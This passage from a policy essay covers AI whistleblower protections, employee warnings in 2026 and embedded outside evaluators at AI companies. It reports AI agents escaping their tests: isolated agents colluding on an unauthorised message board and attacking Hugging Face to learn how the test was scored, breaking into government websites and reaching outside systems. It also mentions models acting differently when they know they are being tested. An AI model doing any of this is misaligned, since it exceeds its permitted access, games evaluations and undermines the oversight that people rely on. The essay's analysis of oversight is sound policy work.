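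The bias could make the retaliation figure too high or too low. A dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, so a list of famous whistleblowers may contain too many people who lost their jobs. But the list leaves out anyone whose employer silenced them before the story got out. The range of 57 to 67% is therefore a poor estimate of the retaliation risk for someone at an AI company who quietly reports a test result to a regulator.

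### What a warning might cost one engineer

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company earns a $300,000 salary and has $1 million in unvested shares, which the engineer will receive only by staying for several more years. Such pay is plausible. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity.

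The engineer is considering a report to a regulator under the Senate bill. The following numbers are invented, though some lean on the studies above:

- The chance of dismissal is 30%, the top of Beri and Baker's range for unjust termination.
- Dismissal costs a year's salary and all the unvested shares, or $1.3 million.
- A dismissed engineer has a 20% chance of winning compensation, which is far above Moberly's figures but allows for settlements.
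- Winning brings double back pay on the salary alone, or $600,000, after four years. Even with interest, the engineer values this at only 80% of what it would be worth today.
- Losing means legal bills of $100,000.

The expected loss from dismissal is 0.3 × $1.3 million, or $390,000. Expected damages are 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 × $600,000, or $28,800, and expected legal bills are 0.3 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $24,000. Legal protection therefore reduces the engineer's expected loss from giving the warning by $4,800, to about $385,000.

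The next table shows changes to one part of the law at a time, except where noted. The rewards are based on an assumed 1% chance that the report leads to a penalty, of which the engineer receives 20% four years later.

| Change in the law | Average result for the engineer |
|---|---|
| None | −$385,000 |
| A reward from a $1 million penalty, the most SB 53 allows per violation | −$384,000 |
| A decision after one year instead of four, valued at 95% | −$380,000 |
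| A 40% chance of winning instead of 20% | −$350,000 |
| Double damages that include the shares | −$289,000 |
| Early court orders that quickly return half of dismissed engineers to work | −$193,000 |
| Damages that include the shares and a 40% chance of winning | −$158,000 |
| A reward from a $600 million penalty | +$575,000 |

A reward changes the result most, but only if the penalty is enormous. The engineer would break even at a penalty of about $240 million. Sharing the largest penalty available under SB 53 would add only $1,600 to the average result. The EU can fine many AI developers up to 3% of turnover, which is the $600 million in the last row for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, but it pays no rewards.

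This result depends heavily on the 1% chance of a reward. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. Many tips are worthless, and an insider with documents should do better than average. But at a 0.2% chance, the $600 million penalty would leave the engineer with an average loss of $193,000, no better than with early court orders. A cautious person would also value a small chance of a large reward at less than its average.

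Without a reward, keeping the engineer employed while the case goes on helps most, because the shares keep vesting and there is much less to recover later. SB 53 allows early court orders, and Gitau and colleagues want them in the federal bill. But it is optimistic to expect half of dismissed engineers to be returned to work quickly, because a judge needs evidence that only the company may have. Roger Boisjoly's experience at Morton Thiokol also shows how unpleasant staying can be.

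The next change is to include the shares in the damages. Gitau and colleagues describe the current law as unsettled, and one recent court held that stock options are not wages. Congress could add equity to the bill with one line of text. Adding it would help much more if employees also had a better chance of winning. Including the shares improves the average result by $96,000 and doubling the chance of winning improves it by $35,000, but doing both improves it by $227,000. At Moberly's success rate of 3.6%, damages that included the shares would add only about $17,000. With damages alone, the engineer would break even only if the chance of winning reached 64%.

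Paying the engineer's legal bills would be worth at most $24,000 to them on average. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, whose founder co-wrote Gitau and colleagues' paper, offers grants for legal defence. The grants may be worth more than that to someone who can't afford to begin a case.

These calculations leave out conscience, which motivated nearly everyone in Beri and Baker's sample, and the value to everyone else of preventing a disaster. Some engineers will report even if they lose $385,000. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to give up far more to keep the right to speak. But if a law depends on such people, those with large families, small savings or uncertain visas will report less.

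### False reports

Companies worry that protection and rewards will encourage employees to make things up, or to report a harmless problem just before a bad performance review. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed. If a regulator punished honest companies because of false tips, companies would expect punishment whatever they did and would have less reason to obey the law. A regulator that rejects false tips avoids this. Evidence from the False Claims Act suggests that larger rewards don't necessarily lower the quality of reports.

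A whistleblower office needs enough staff to sort its tips. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC has 30 to 50 people to handle its tips, or between 500 and 830 tips per person each year. A tip about an AI model may also be harder to check than one about a false invoice. An office that lacked staff or expertise could trouble safe companies and miss a report that mattered. Missed reports would also discourage future ones, because at least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act.

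The reward must also not exceed the penalty. Otherwise, an employee and a company could agree to break the law, collect the reward and split the profit.

### Security secrets

The details that make a warning credible may also help an attacker. The Senate bill limits this risk by protecting only reports made to the government or inside the company. But it covers reports to any member of Congress, and those 535 offices have very different standards of security. Congress could name a few recipients with secure systems and staff who understand the subject. In most cases an employee can also describe a danger without explaining how to exploit it.

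Employees also face a legal risk if they reveal trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives them immunity when they do so confidentially to the government, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Someone warning of a danger that breaks no law doesn't clearly qualify. The Senate bill may not solve this, because it protects only a "lawful act", and a company could argue that handing over its secrets was not lawful. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

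Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect employees who go public if earlier reports brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if official reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Classified information would stay excluded. The EU directive already has similar exceptions. The futility exception is the hardest to justify for AI, because an employee who has lost faith in the company could almost always claim it, and nobody can take back a published method of attack.

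### Going round the company

If the government pays for reports, employees may take a problem straight to a regulator when a manager could have fixed it in a day. They may even let it grow, because a larger violation brings a larger penalty and so a larger reward. The SEC has tried to prevent this. If an employee reports internally first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of the internal report when it decides on a reward, so the employee isn't disadvantaged by the delay. The SEC can also pay more to someone who used the company's own reporting system.

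Badly drafted protection can also push people to report outside the organisation. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who had told only a manager was not covered. The AI bill avoids this problem by protecting internal reports on the same terms as external ones.

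Requiring employees to report AI risks internally first would be a mistake, because a manager could hold up the report until after the launch. New York expects employees to report to their employer first, but excuses them if they reasonably fear an imminent and serious danger, or believe that a supervisor already knows and will not act.

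## Public warnings and outside inspectors

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to a manager or a government office. The AI employees who attracted the most attention between 2024 and 2026 went to the public instead. Outsiders could not check most of what these employees said. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators in to look for themselves.

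### What the 2024 letter asked for

Thirteen current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed the open letter on the right to warn in June 2024. Six withheld their names. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by taking away equity they have earned;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
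- to let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Companies have done the most to meet the first request, though not entirely because of the letter. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms shortly before it, and Anthropic stopped enforcing its own against safety critics the month after. Companies have met about half of the second request. Several now have anonymous reporting channels, and California requires them of large developers, but the reports go to the company's own officers and directors rather than to an independent body. Progress on the third is hard to judge, because companies have tolerated a good deal of public criticism without saying exactly what they allow.

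No frontier AI company appears to have accepted the fourth request. Companies have the most reason to refuse this one, because it would let the employee decide when the other routes had failed.

### A petition that the bosses signed

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

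The petition has 1,171 signatures, about a third of them (394) from OpenAI. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against this sort of thinking the same day. Some critics suspected that leading companies wanted regulation to change the rules now that they were falling behind.

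An OpenAI employee therefore risked little by signing, and less than a Meta employee did. The 394 signatures show that many OpenAI employees shared the worry, but not that they would report a bad test result to a manager who wanted to launch the model.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity by leaving.

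The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. By 13 September they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, by the count of paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. (A view means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen.)

Coxon's warning was about the direction of the whole industry more than any particular test or broken rule, so few whistleblower laws would have covered it. It also gave outsiders little to verify. It was credible because his colleagues agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more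 than I disagree with him."

A company cannot easily dismiss an unhappy former employee when its chief executive agrees with him. That the two agree also suggests that Anthropic had not suppressed the warning. Its leaders already knew about the danger and had decided to keep building, partly because they thought stopping would leave the technology to authoritarian states. paddo concludes that the dispute was never about the facts. If so, telling Anthropic's leaders again would have achieved little, and Coxon had more to gain by telling people who had not yet made up their minds.

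Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action, but others were unmoved. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the hearing after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied. The Straits Times article *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the source for this account, also lists two other former insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, among the expected witnesses.

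### The month that followed

Most of the dates below come from Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Date in September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Coxon resigns |
| 9 | Anthropic discloses a fourth case of a Claude model reaching outside systems during a test; OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
| 12 | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down and promises to let evaluators in; Sam Altman says OpenAI will do the same |
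| 19 | President Trump announces an "AI Force" and promises not to hinder the industry |
| 25 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 | OpenAI says it will not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns |
| 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord; The New York Times reports that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about monitoring |

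The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The companies' promises were therefore all voluntary, and OpenAI could end its pause whenever it chose.

The pledges to slow down were also modest. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, without stopping training or technical progress. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run two of the other leading developers, endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment. Four paying users of AI chatbots then sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei had foreseen some of this, writing that companies would need government support to coordinate.

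### How much the warnings caused

Much of this was under way before Coxon posted anything. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 10 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters demanding to know how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped their tests. In late July John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while". The petition came out six weeks before Coxon resigned.

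Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation, but he says he wrote it because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He may have left Coxon out to avoid seeming to give in to a former employee. Still, four days is a short time to invent a three-step plan, and METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. OpenAI's pause came as the public was learning that its agents had also got into government websites.

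Coxon seems to have had more effect on politicians. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI staff had produced, including from lawmakers who rarely take a strong position on AI. The Hugging Face attack had been public for about seven weeks by then, so the attack alone doesn't explain why they spoke up that week.

Leike's resignation in 2024 is a rough comparison. He was more senior than Coxon and also complained that his company was putting safety second, but no AI agents had broken into anyone's servers by then. People may have paid more attention to Coxon because they had just seen a small version of what he feared. But Coxon also wrote in much starker terms, and his colleagues backed him within hours, so it is unclear how much difference the break-ins made.

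Most likely, the break-ins prompted the companies to act, while Coxon made the political reaction broader and faster. Neither was enough to get a federal law passed that month.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outside evaluators used to test a model mostly in its finished form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether anyone is monitoring the model, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. (Apollo Research sells evaluation and monitoring, so it benefits if companies accept this argument.)

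METR's investigation of the attack, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. No outsider could have established this without OpenAI's records. However, METR investigated only after the attack, at the invitation of the company responsible.

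An embedded assessor is meant to notice such a problem earlier by working inside the company, with access close to an employee's and some right to publish. Anthropic took in six METR staff in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also notes.

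OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It announced the arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

The table compares three of these agreements with the position of resident inspectors, who work full-time at American nuclear plants for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

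| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Four months | Permanent, but each inspector moves on within seven years |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | The same as regular employees, by law |
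| Limits on reports | The company can require redactions | The company can seek redactions and bars results on internal-only models | May explain publicly what limited its work | The NRC withholds security details and trade secrets |
| What keeps it going | The company's promise | A new agreement, which both sides intend to make in 2027 | A new agreement | Federal regulations |

### Where the agreements fall short

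Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

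The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If Apollo Research is right, these models can cause harm before anyone outside the company has heard of them. However, the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A warning from Transluce could therefore reach directors without passing through the executives who want a release, even if the public never sees it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company refused.

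Anthropic's agreement is broader, but it also allows heavy redaction. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know about these redactions only because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them.

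The assessment still revealed a difference between what Anthropic said publicly and privately about how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company had said publicly in August that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. It was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one, and only someone who had read both could have noticed.

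Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a financial auditor would also have to consider friendships with the people being examined.

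The objection about authority is the stronger one, because an evaluator who might lose access has a reason to soften a report. Amodei seems to accept that promises are not enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes making embedded evaluators part of federal law.

### The accord's end-of-year deadline

The White House accord could extend outside checks to companies that have not volunteered for them. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI unit and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September. They committed their companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review their findings.

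On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before the auditors know what standards to apply. The auditors could use January to learn how each company works, but a company could also choose an auditor it expects to be undemanding. California signed two laws in September that may eventually help by setting up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

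Unlike embedded assessors, auditors usually check whether a company has followed a set of rules, so they can miss a danger that the rules don't mention. The accord is also voluntary, and a company can meet its deadline by hiring a weak auditor on 30 December.

### What resident inspectors catch and miss

Amodei cites bank supervision, in which government examiners work alongside the bank's staff, as the precedent for embedded evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has put resident inspectors in nuclear plants since the late 1970s. A plant's owner must give them immediate access and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming.

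There is some evidence that being close helps. The economists Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela studied what happened when US bank regulators closed local offices. The banks that those offices had supervised took on more debt, and their risk of failure rose, compared with similar banks. The nuclear evidence is more anecdotal. In 2010 NRC inspectors found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was badly prepared for a severe flood. The owner disputed this but improved its defences, and in June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant. (The reactor had been shut down for refuelling since April, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors prevented.)

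Inspectors have also missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years with resident inspectors on site. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have found and prevented the damage. Inspectors had seen some of the signs but not realised what they meant, and the plant's owner had given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information.

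Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had government examiners in its offices while its employees were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2010 examiners spoke to one of the bank's executives about 700 whistleblower complaints over sales incentives. A later review by the examiners' agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found no sign that they had followed up. Regulators did not fine the bank over the accounts until 2016.

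Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, even though its supervisors had legal powers that no AI assessor has. If METR finds something alarming at Anthropic, it can tell the company and, within limits, the public, but it cannot order anyone to stop.

### Why inspectors still need employees

In 2007 the NRC received a complaint that security guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It referred the complaint to the plant's owner, who reported finding no evidence. One of the guards, Kerry Beal, then filmed colleagues asleep, and a television station broadcast the video that September. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant throughout, but guards were unlikely to sleep where an inspector could see them.

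An AI company is harder to inspect because there is so much to read. Suppose it produces 2,000 test records in a month, five of which show a serious problem, and the evaluators have time to read 100 chosen at random. They have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one that shows the problem. If ten employees know about the problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling the evaluators, the evaluators have an 89% chance of hearing about it. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each employee's chance of telling them to 5%, the evaluators' chance of hearing about it falls to 40%.

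These numbers are invented, and evaluators can use AI to search far more than 100 records. But a search cannot find an objection someone made aloud in a meeting, or a test a manager decided not to run. Employees can also tell an evaluator which of the true statements in a summary is misleading.

The three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 matter to the assessors who arrived afterwards. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's main contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's protocols for the new assessors include a section on discussions with employees. Clear rules should make people more willing to talk, provided they don't have to ask a manager for permission or have one in the room.

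An evaluator could also survey staff anonymously about whether they feel safe talking to it, and publish the answer with its report.

### The companies' case for limits

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything that bears on safety because some of the information would help people misuse a model and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see the withheld evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. We accept something similar from financial auditors, who tell shareholders whether the accounts are fair without publishing every invoice.

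The commercial reason is also partly a safety reason. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If METR had published exactly how Anthropic was speeding up its research, rivals could have copied the methods, and AI would have advanced even faster. Companies also have reason to worry about spies, and every additional person with access could leak information. An evaluator that works at two rival companies, as METR does, could accidentally carry secrets from one to the other.

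These reasons justify some secrecy, but a company could give the same reasons for removing something merely embarrassing. METR and Transluce reduce this problem by saying when redactions affected their conclusions, though a reader still can't tell whether the missing evidence was dangerous or just embarrassing.

A nuclear plant's owner can ask for parts of a report to stay secret, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to agree. Anthropic makes that decision itself, and at OpenAI an assessor who objects can appeal only to executives and then to a committee of the foundation's board. A government office whose staff have security clearances could review disputed redactions without publishing the redacted text, much as the NRC does.
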